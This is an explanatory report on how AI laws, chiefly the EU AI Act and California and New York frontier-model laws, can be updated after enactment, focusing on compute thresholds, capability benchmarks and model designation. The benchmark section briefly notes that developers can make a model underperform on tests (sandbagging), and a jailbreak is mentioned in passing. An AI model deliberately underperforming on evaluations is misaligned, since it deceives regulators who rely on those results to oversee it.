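# How AI risk evidence can change a law after it passes: review clauses, delegated acts and threshold updates

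## How an AI law can change after it passes

Most laws stay as they are until a legislature votes to amend them, but several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) also contain provisions for changing their own rules after enactment. The main examples are the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and two American state laws on the most advanced models, one in California and one in New York. Some of these provisions let a government body rewrite part of the law itself, while others only require it to study the law and report its findings. Each provision creates an entry point, or a stage after a law has passed at which evidence can lead an authority to change a rule or how it applies the rule. Researchers, companies and advocacy groups can therefore still influence these laws years after the vote, if their evidence reaches the right authority in time and concerns something that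 authority has the legal power to change.

### The three laws

The AI Act sorts AI by risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, counts nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, remain lawful, but their providers will have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone high-risk uses, and the requirements apply to them from 2 December 2027. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and underlie many AI products. The most capable or influential of these are "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models), and their providers must also assess and reduce the risks the models pose. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises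 general-purpose models. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office and can send it formal alerts about particular models.

The state laws are narrower and apply to frontier models, which are foundation models (the American term for general-purpose models) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law, SB 53, puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins's *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Those developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to revise it. The revisions, which she signed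 in March 2026, bring the act close to California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Training compute

All three laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's training, to identify models that need closer attention. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law presumes or declares that extra duties apply. The EU's threshold for systemic-risk models is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure.

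For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text it processes, a common rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in the training text. The six comes from about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust that parameter. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

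6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model would be over the EU's threshold and well under the American one. Its developer could calculate this before training began, from two numbers it had already chosen, which is much of compute's appeal as a legal criterion.

### Why legislators plan for change

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill on frontier models, and asked a group of academics to advise the state instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), their final report, was published in June 2025. It discusses the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Officials have to make decisions about AI before much evidence exists. Early rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if officials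 wait for strong evidence, the harm may happen first.

A legislature can ease the dilemma by acting on the evidence it has and arranging for someone to review the law later. As part of their answer, Bommasani and colleagues suggest using the law itself to generate evidence, through disclosures by developers, access for outside researchers and reports of harmful incidents. This evidence is much less useful if nobody is responsible for acting on it.

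Thresholds are the part of an AI law that most needs updating. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Under American banking law, for example, banks with $250 billion or more in assets are supervised more closely. Any such line is somewhat arbitrary, because most risks rise gradually. A compute threshold is also weak because compute is only a proxy for what legislators care about, and the relationship between the two is changing. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with less training compute. Developers now use more compute when a model is answering questions, which a count of training operations leaves out. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, known as distillation, which complicates the count.

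For these reasons, Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute only as an easy first filter, if at all, and would let officials change the metric as well as the threshold. Tests of dangerous capabilities track risk more closely than compute does, but nobody can run them until the model exists, and nobody can count a model's users until its release. Changing the metric therefore also changes how early a developer learns that the law covers its model. The European Commission expects the set of models it classes as posing systemic risk to change as the state of the art moves and as society adapts to more advanced models.

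Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, thought that the draft of the California report put too little emphasis on updating. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments they submitted in a personal capacity, they wrote, "Updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy." They expect a fixed definition to fail by default. It may keep burdening large models that experience has shown to be harmless, miss smaller models that have become dangerous, or do both.

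Legislatures can amend a law through the ordinary process. California has amended its data-breach notification law several times as evidence of new threats emerged, as Bommasani and colleagues note. But every amendment needs a sponsor, a majority and time on the legislative calendar, and a compute threshold may need revision much more often than a data-breach law's list of data types.

Arnold and Bernardo discuss three of the harder objections to updating a law after it passes. Companies may be unable to plan if the rules keep changing, an agency may stretch the law to cover things its drafters never intended, and the agency may lack the staff or knowledge to do the job. They propose reviews at predictable intervals with set procedures, a named updater with adequate resources, and a purpose clause that limits how far an update can go. Such a clause might confine updates to models that are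 the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a stated risk. But a clause narrow enough to prevent overreach will also keep the updater from acting on evidence of a danger that the drafters did not foresee.

More than 60 people and organisations sent comments on the California draft. Those who wrote about thresholds broadly agreed that thresholds cannot stay fixed, but disagreed about whether compute is worth using as a measure at all.

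### The instruments

The table lists the instruments through which a law or its application can change. They are ordered by how directly they link evidence to a binding change, starting with the most direct.

| Instrument | Who adopts it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rulemaking | An agency with power from the legislature | Binding rules within that power, sometimes including the law's definitions |
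| Delegated act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Non-essential parts of an EU law, including its text |
| Implementing act | Usually the Commission, with a committee of national experts | Binding details of how an EU law operates, but not its text |
| Full amendment | The legislature | Any part of the law |
| Recommendation to a legislature | An agency | Nothing until the legislature acts |
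| Review clause requiring a report | The Commission or an agency | Nothing until someone acts on the report |
| Guidelines | The Commission or an agency | How the authority reads and applies the law, without binding force |

In agency rulemaking, the body that weighs the evidence also writes the binding rule. New York's legislature gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power over the RAISE Act, and a new office there will oversee the law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. One version of California's SB 1047 would have had an agency issue regulations every year to update the definition of the models the bill covered, subject to approval by a new board. However, Arnold and Bernardo describe the bill's final draft as having no update mechanism except an adjustment for inflation.

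A delegated act is a binding measure by which the European Commission amends or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2016) requires legislators to spell out the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power, and to keep the essential elements for themselves. The Commission notes that, in general, only legislation can amend the AI Act, but that the Commission itself may adapt the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Although these parts are legally non-essential, changing either one can decide which companies face costly duties.

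Before adopting a delegated act under the AI Act, the Commission must consult experts from each member state. The European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two legislative bodies, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either body stops the act, but requires a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. The two bodies can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026), the AI Act's first major amendment, the original grant of power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either body opposes renewal. These controls resemble the ones Arnold and Bernardo recommend for California.

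Implementing acts are also binding, but they cannot change the law that authorises them. The Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts* describes how committees of national experts review the Commission's drafts. Under the stricter of the two procedures, the Commission cannot adopt a draft if 55% of the experts, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote against it. The AI Act now provides for one such act on how companies may inspect the AI Office's file in enforcement proceedings, a procedural matter to which evidence about AI risk has little relevance.

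A full amendment can change any part of a law, including the essential elements that delegated acts cannot change. The Commission proposed one such amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It added a prohibition on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual imagery of real people without their consent. In the preamble, the legislators pointed to the spread of such systems since the AI Act's adoption. The regulation also postponed the rules for high-risk uses in Annex III by sixteen months. Someone whose evidence persuades a legislature to reopen a law has no control over what else the legislature changes.

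An agency's recommendation to the legislature is a weaker instrument that can lead to an amendment. It often follows from an update duty, which is an obligation to assess a law's definitions or rules regularly and recommend changes. California's Department of Technology has such a duty under section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code, starting on 1 January 2027. California legislators wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

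A review clause obliges an authority to assess a law, or part of it, by a set date or at set intervals. Article 112 of the AI Act contains several. The Commission must assess the list of prohibited practices and Annex III every year and send its findings to Parliament and the Council. It must also carry out broader evaluations from 2028. It is required to propose amendments only "if necessary", so a review can lawfully end with a report and no proposal.

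Guidelines are not binding, unlike the regulations, directives and decisions that EUR-Lex's *The European Union's secondary law* lists as binding. They can still have a quick effect in practice. The European Commission (2025) used guidelines to explain which companies must comply with the rules on general-purpose models, and it can revise such guidelines without a vote in Parliament or the Council.

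### Four questions to ask of any entry point

The body that gathers the evidence often has no power to make the change. In the EU, the scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides whether to classify it as a systemic-risk model. In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature, which votes on them.

Evidence counts only if it addresses the legal test, meaning the conditions a law sets for making a given change. When the Commission considers amending the AI Act after a review, it must take particular account of technological developments and of effects on health, safety and fundamental rights. California's department must judge whether definitions such as "frontier model" still match the technology, the scientific literature and accepted standards. A careful study of how chatbots affect mental health could therefore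 matter a great deal to the Commission but hardly at all to the department.

Researchers who want to inform a review need to know its intake window and evidence cut-off as well as the deadline for the decision. The intake window is the period in which the authority accepts submissions, and the evidence cut-off is the date after which it no longer considers new data or studies. Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider findings from "other relevant bodies or sources", which leaves room for outside researchers. But it sets dates only for the Commission's own work, so researchers have to look elsewhere for the intake window.

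If a study showed that a lawful, unregulated use of AI seriously harms people's rights, the Commission could add that use to Annex III by delegated act, provided the legal test is met. The Commission cannot change the list of prohibited practices this way, so a ban would need a full amendment, even though the same yearly review covers both lists.

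## Revising the EU compute threshold for systemic-risk models

The AI Act's compute threshold is a single number, 10^25 FLOP, that the Commission can replace by delegated act, so it looks like the easiest rule in the Act to update. Legislators settled on it in late 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model. The Commission was planning an update in the summer of 2025, but by early December 2026 it had not changed the number and did not appear to have published a draft replacement.

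### What Article 51 allows

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate an individual model that it considers equivalent. A provider can hardly apply that definition to a model it has yet to train, so paragraph 2 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. If the provider wants to argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, it is responsible for making that case.

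Paragraph 3 requires the European Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2 and to supplement "benchmarks and indicators". Under the consolidated text that the Commission publishes, it must do so in light of technological developments, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art".

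Amending the threshold can mean raising or lowering it. Supplementing benchmarks and indicators means adding other ways to recognise a high-impact model, such as test scores. Neither power clearly allows officials to stop using training compute as a measure. Bommasani and colleagues wanted officials to be able to change the metric as well as the number, and Article 51 perhaps gives them half of that power. This reading is open to some dispute because paragraph 3 refers to thresholds in paragraph 1, which contains no number, only the requirement of high-impact capabilities.

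The legal test is whether the thresholds still reflect the state of the art. Evidence on how much compute the leading developers use, what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can now do, or how quickly training methods are improving is relevant to that test. Submissions about compliance costs or the AI Office's workload are not, though they may sway the Commission.

Paragraph 3 sets no deadline for delegated acts, though legislators can include one. The omnibus of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to adopt certain acts on high-risk systems by 2 August 2027. Where a law sets no deadline, the Commission decides when to act, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains. The duty created by the word "shall" therefore begins only once the Commission itself concludes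 that a change is necessary. There is also no set period for submitting evidence and no cut-off date for it. Under the Act's preamble, the AI Office should engage with scientists, industry and civil society on the thresholds, but the Office decides when and how.

### From a draft to a binding number

Article 97 of the Act governs the procedure. The Commission consults the member states' experts and normally posts its draft for four weeks on its feedback website, where anyone can comment. It then adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. The notification starts a three-month objection period, which can be extended to six months. If both bodies announce early that they will not object, the delegated act can take effect sooner.

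Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but cannot edit it. If the Commission chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a government wanted 5 × 10^25, the government would have to argue for the lower figure during the expert consultation or gather a qualified majority in the Council to block the whole act.

Without early clearance, a new threshold takes at least four months to go from published draft to binding rule, and at least seven with an extension. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6 in seven months. The Commission would therefore have to base the threshold on a forecast of the state of the art on the day the act takes effect.

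Developers face a similar problem. A large training run typically takes two to six months, so a company could start training under one threshold and finish under another. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding projected ranges for future thresholds so that developers can plan.

The feedback period comes after the Commission has drafted a figure, so evidence meant to shape that figure has to arrive earlier. So far, the best-documented way to contribute such evidence has been by invitation. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts and worked closely with the AI Office. The experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models and produced six published studies, including the one by Erben and colleagues. The studies carry a notice that they do not represent the Commission's position.

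### The debate since 2025

On 30 July 2025, the regulatory news service MLex published *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). It reported that the Commission would present its plan for updating the threshold on 18 September, at a meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act. According to the article, France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

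The French and German argument is about industrial policy, which the legal test does not cover. The experts' argument that progress in AI has made the threshold outdated fits the test well. A delegated act could satisfy both groups, but it could be justified only by the experts' argument.

The Joint Research Centre published its six studies in October 2025, and Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure California uses. A month later CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objected that using one-dimensional numerical thresholds was a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a technology works. Raising the threshold would not address this objection, because the law would still rely on a one-dimensional number.

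In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for implementing the Act that year. It had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down the list, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. But according to LexisNexis's summary of the same report, the priorities included a review of the compute threshold. The two accounts are probably compatible, since the designation criteria are in an annex that the Commission can amend under a separate power.

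In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, published on 9 April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that the Commission had not committed to updating the compute threshold, although experts and governments had urged an update and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months.

The omnibus that took effect in July left Article 51 unchanged. This is weak evidence that legislators still thought 10^25 was right, because the Commission had wanted to handle the threshold separately and kept the power to do so. On 2 August the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, so the 2023 figure now helps determine which companies it can sanction for failing to manage systemic risk.

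### How many models exceed the threshold

Hardware explains much of the pressure to revise the threshold. Training compute is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the time they run and the share of peak speed they achieve. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Training runs usually achieve 20% to 60% of the peak. At 40%, Meta's cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which xAI had installed in Memphis by July 2024, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about a month.

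Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, searched for every publicly disclosed model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by checking recent releases from the large laboratories, the top of benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded open models. It found 33, plus another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. The list ends with releases from mid-2025, so the number must be considerably higher by now. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative.

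Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate. Of the remaining 25, all but those two have estimates below 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at that level would have exempted at least 23 from the presumption. Those 23 include two from Mistral, a French company and the only European developer on the list, with estimates of 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Counting the models above the threshold is difficult because many developers no longer disclose the size of their models or their training data. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches an undisclosed model's score. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the compute of each known model in turn and estimating it, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the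 Chinese company Alibaba, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. That error was slightly smaller than the average.

The forecasts are even less certain. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their projections range from 25 to 2,007. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the numbers for the end of 2028, with 90% intervals, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

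| Estimate | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, releases to mid-2025 | 33 | At least 2 |
| Erben and colleagues, August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 | No figure |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and the true counts all fell within the intervals. But intervals this wide are easy to hit, and those years came before developers began to spend heavily on training models to reason. The projected counts are less certain than the trend, which is that the number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster every year. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would hold down the number of covered models for a few years at most, since by 2028 more models will probably exceed 10^26 than exceeded 10^25 in mid-2025.

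Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold that moves with the largest model would instead capture about the same number of models each year. If it covered models within a factor of 10 of the largest model's training compute when each is released, the median forecast is about 15 models a year. The median is 7 for a factor of about 3, and 21 or 22 for a factor of about 30. The intervals around these forecasts are also wide.

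If the threshold were set at a tenth of the training compute of the largest known model, one company's decision to disclose could change it for every developer. In mid-2025 the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Grok-3, which would have put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If xAI had not disclosed its training run, the largest would have been Claude Opus 4 and the threshold would have been 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third as high. Erben and colleagues object more generally that a dynamic threshold makes planning difficult and gives leading laboratories a reason to time their disclosures or withhold information.

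### Raising or lowering it

The number of models above the threshold is a problem only if the law is meant to cover a few of them. Suppose that better training methods reduce the compute needed for some fixed capability threefold every year. What took 10^25 FLOP at the start would take, three years later,

10^25 ÷ 3^3 = 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

A threshold meant to cover every model with that capability would have to fall to the same figure. But if the compute of the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year, it will be 64 to 125 times as large after three years. A threshold meant to stay in proportion to that compute would have to rise to between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

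The threefold rate is only an illustration. Erben and colleagues think that compute has grown faster than algorithms have improved, but they stress that the measurement is uncertain. Experiments at the scale of frontier models are prohibitively expensive, and breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. They ask whether regulators could pay for ablation studies, in which researchers retrain a model without a particular improvement to see how much it contributed.

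Prices cannot replace such studies, because better chips reduce the cost of each operation without changing how many operations a capability requires. Erben and colleagues cite a figure that puts this reduction at a factor of about 1.35 a year. The price a company charges for using a model is even less closely related to its training compute.

Even if the threshold stays the same, its effect changes over time. As the most advanced models use more compute, the threshold covers more models that are well behind the frontier. Models just below the threshold also become more capable as methods improve.

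Erben and colleagues favour updating the threshold so that it keeps covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because compute identifies the leading models much more reliably than it tracks a given capability over time. They argue that the current threshold of 10^25 covers earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. They concede that it may be reasonable if policymakers want broader coverage, and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

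Their other argument is that the AI Office can thoroughly examine only a limited number of models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Even the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028 would leave that team with about three models per person.

The argument for tracking a fixed capability is that a more advanced model elsewhere does not make an existing one less dangerous. If a model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen was a systemic risk in 2024, a model with the same ability is still one in 2027, when many more developers can afford to train it. Society may have adapted in the meantime, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and Erben and colleagues count adaptation as a reason to raise the threshold. But society can adapt to one risk without adapting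 to another, so someone would have to show that it had adapted to each risk that matters.

This view would be hard to administer if applied literally. A threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would be less than four times the 10^23 FLOP at which a model starts to count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines. The systemic-risk class would then include a large share of ordinary models, although legislators intended it for the most capable ones.

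The Act's wording fits a threshold that follows the frontier better than one tied to a fixed level of capability. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it provides for revisions so that the threshold will "reflect the state of the art". Both standards move as models improve. The reference to hardware efficiency also supports this reading, because more efficient hardware lets developers train larger models but doesn't change how much compute a fixed capability requires.

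The other side can cite the preamble, which says that thresholds should be strong predictors of systemic risk as well as of capability. It can also cite algorithmic improvements, the first example of a technological development in Article 51(3), which can justify a lower threshold even if the aim is to follow the frontier. If a new method let developers match the best models with a tenth of the compute, models with high-impact capabilities would start to appear below the threshold, which would have to fall for the presumption to cover them. Whether changes in the state of the art justify a higher or lower threshold is therefore an empirical question. The evidence from 2025 supported a higher one, because compute was growing fast and few models were near the frontier.

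The effect of a higher threshold depends largely on what happens to the models it no longer covers. For those models, Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power to designate models one by one, and they see lowering the threshold as a last resort. This somewhat weakens their argument from capacity, because designation requires officials to notice a model, gather evidence about it and defend a decision, whereas a presumption makes the provider come forward. For a team of 36, twenty designations could easily be more work than twenty notifications.

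### Where training compute misleads

Both positions assume that training compute is a useful indicator of what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the best-known case for this. It argued that compute was the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, can be measured early and can be checked by outsiders. The Joint Research Centre's study reaches much the same conclusion, but it is not independent support, because Heim co-wrote both. Another of the study's co-authors, Jaime Sevilla, heads Epoch AI, which supplied much of the data.

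The correlation between compute and capability is strongest for pre-training, the first and usually largest phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Across 231 language models, Epoch AI found that those trained with more compute tended to predict text better. Compute also predicts average performance across many tasks to some extent, but it doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task, and legislators tend to worry about particular abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

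Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model attempts problems, receives a score for each attempt and adjusts its parameters to score better. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. For R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, they cite a figure of about 20% for everything after pre-training, and its reasoning improved by more than that share would suggest. If a company can keep improving an old base model this way with little compute, the model's capabilities will rise while its total training compute barely increases. Erben and colleagues write that this would make compute thresholds entirely ineffective. They saw no sign of it in 2025, when companies were still putting their savings into larger training runs.

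Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to count. Google DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero entirely on games the program played against itself. Choosing each move by search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP, so counting only the updates to the network would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count the search as well, because the games depended on the model's state at the time and had little value for training anything else.

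The proposed general rule is to count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material specific to that model. Developers would report two estimates, one from hardware use and one from parameters and data, and regulators would take the geometric mean. In a comparison of 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Minor operations totaling less than 20% of the compute would not need detailed tracking. That 20% margin makes no difference for most models, but it can determine whether a model just below the threshold is classified as systemic-risk.

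Distillation from a larger model creates a bigger gap. The proposed rule counts the larger model's computation if it guides the smaller model directly during training, but not if it generates a set of examples that anyone could reuse. The rule also excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Yet a small model can improve a great deal from such examples. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. The result covers a single test, and small models still lack the breadth of large ones.

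The exclusion also departs from the Act's preamble, which lists the generation of synthetic data among the activities that count towards cumulative compute. Erben and colleagues leave out reusable data for practical reasons. A developer may generate a hundred answers and keep one, and nobody can say how much compute to attribute to that answer. Still, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover different models depending on whether compute was counted by their method or the preamble's.

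A model's capabilities also depend on the compute it uses when answering. A model that reasons at length, or produces many answers and selects the best, can outperform a larger one that responds at once. Erben and colleagues consider this compute outside the scope of a threshold for developers, since it is used after the model's release. Leaving it out keeps the rule simple, but two models with identical training compute can then differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much compute their users apply. Epoch AI gave no compute estimates for OpenAI's o1 and o3 because their test scores partly reflect this extra computation.

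Most of these problems make a model more capable than one would expect from its training compute, but merging models has the opposite effect. A developer who combines two separately trained models adds up the compute of both, while the capabilities grow much less. No single compute threshold can correct both kinds of error.

### Adding tests of capability

The Commission's other power under Article 51(3), to supplement benchmarks and indicators, is better suited to such errors. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another of the Joint Research Centre's studies, set out a way to use it. (A companion study on how widely models are used deals with designation.)

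They start from a table of test scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. The tests include MMLU-Pro, which covers academic knowledge, GPQA-diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and others on mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, exploits this by finding the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Each model then receives a single score:

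capability score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + w₂ × (score on test 2) + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on come from the analysis, so nobody has to decide how much mathematics should count relative to programming. The enforcement authority picks a reference model, and models that reach the corresponding threshold have high-impact capabilities.

A score like this would reflect gains from reinforcement learning, distillation or better data, however much compute they used. It is also closer to the Act's definition, which refers to capabilities and does not mention compute. But the AI Office can get a warning before training starts only from a compute figure, so using both measures works better than using either alone.

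Test results vary with the wording of the questions, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation can train or prompt its model to underperform, which is known as sandbagging. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Leading models already score close to the maximum on HumanEval, the programming test in the proposal, so it no longer distinguishes well between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose updating the tests every six months, with a group of experts from several disciplines overseeing the choice. If each update needed its own delegated act, with three to six months for objections, the next would be due almost as soon as the last took effect. The Commission would probably have to fix the method in the act and leave the choice of tests to the AI Office, but how far Article 51(3) allows that is untested.

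The choice of reference model revives the dispute over whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. If the authority keeps the same reference model for years, the score stays tied to a fixed level of capability, and the number of covered models will grow as the technology spreads. If it picks a newer model at each update, the score moves with the frontier. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat this choice as a matter of law, policy and risk, and leave it to the authority.

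## Supplying evidence on single models, the code of practice and guidelines

Evidence can change which models the AI Act covers, and what their providers must do, even if the Commission doesn't change the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission can designate an individual model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model. It can also revise its guidelines on how to read the Act, and it assesses the code of practice that providers can follow to show compliance. None of these actions has a fixed date, so researchers can submit evidence as soon as they have a finding, but nobody has to respond by a deadline.

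### Designating a model below the threshold

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate a general-purpose model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and the Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII. The provider's extra duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision.

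The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that this standard changes as the most advanced models improve. A study therefore has to compare the model with the leading models at the time. Proof that a small model matches GPT-4 would have been strong evidence in 2023 but is weak in late 2026.

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, which excludes some worrying ones. The guidelines' 10^23 FLOP threshold applies only to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. Even above that threshold, a model does not count as general-purpose if it competently performs only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines' examples include models for transcription, chess and weather forecasting trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model that only designs proteins would probably not count either, even though Annex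 XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. Someone who wanted the Commission to designate it would first have to show that it performs a wide range of distinct tasks.

The table lists the criteria in Annex XIII, with evidence that someone outside the company might be able to supply.

| Criterion | Possible outside evidence |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | A count from openly released weights |
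| Quality or size of the training data | Estimates from the developer's documentation |
| Training compute, or its cost, time or energy use | Estimates from the hardware and the length of training |
| Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | A comparison with the best models of the same type |
| Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including autonomy and access to tools | Tests run on this model and on current leading models |
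| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Customer numbers that the provider has published |
| Number of registered end-users | User numbers that the provider has published |

The annex doesn't weight the criteria or specify how many a model must meet. Parameters, data and compute mostly measure size, so they will rarely help the case for designating a model below the threshold. That case will usually depend on test results or user numbers.

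A usable finding on capabilities might be that, with the same tools and number of attempts, a distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores about as well as the current leaders on several demanding tests that the AI Office can rerun. A single successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) would not be enough, because it shows weak safeguards, which a model can have at any level of capability.

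### Evidence on reach

A model that passes 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. This is only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission would still have to conclude that the model's overall impact is equivalent to that of high-impact capabilities. The count includes every business to which the provider has made the model available, even those that do not use it, so a large cloud company could probably pass 10,000 with every model in its catalogue, including obsolete ones.

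Lawyers could disagree about whether reach alone is enough for a model to count as presenting systemic risk. The Act's preamble describes a model as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. The Act's definition of systemic risk, however, covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The guidelines support both readings. They state, based on the definition, that a model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risk, but they also allow the Commission to accept this argument from a provider and still designate the model later under Annex XIII. Nobody can be sure that the Commission can designate a widely used model without high-impact capabilities until it tries.

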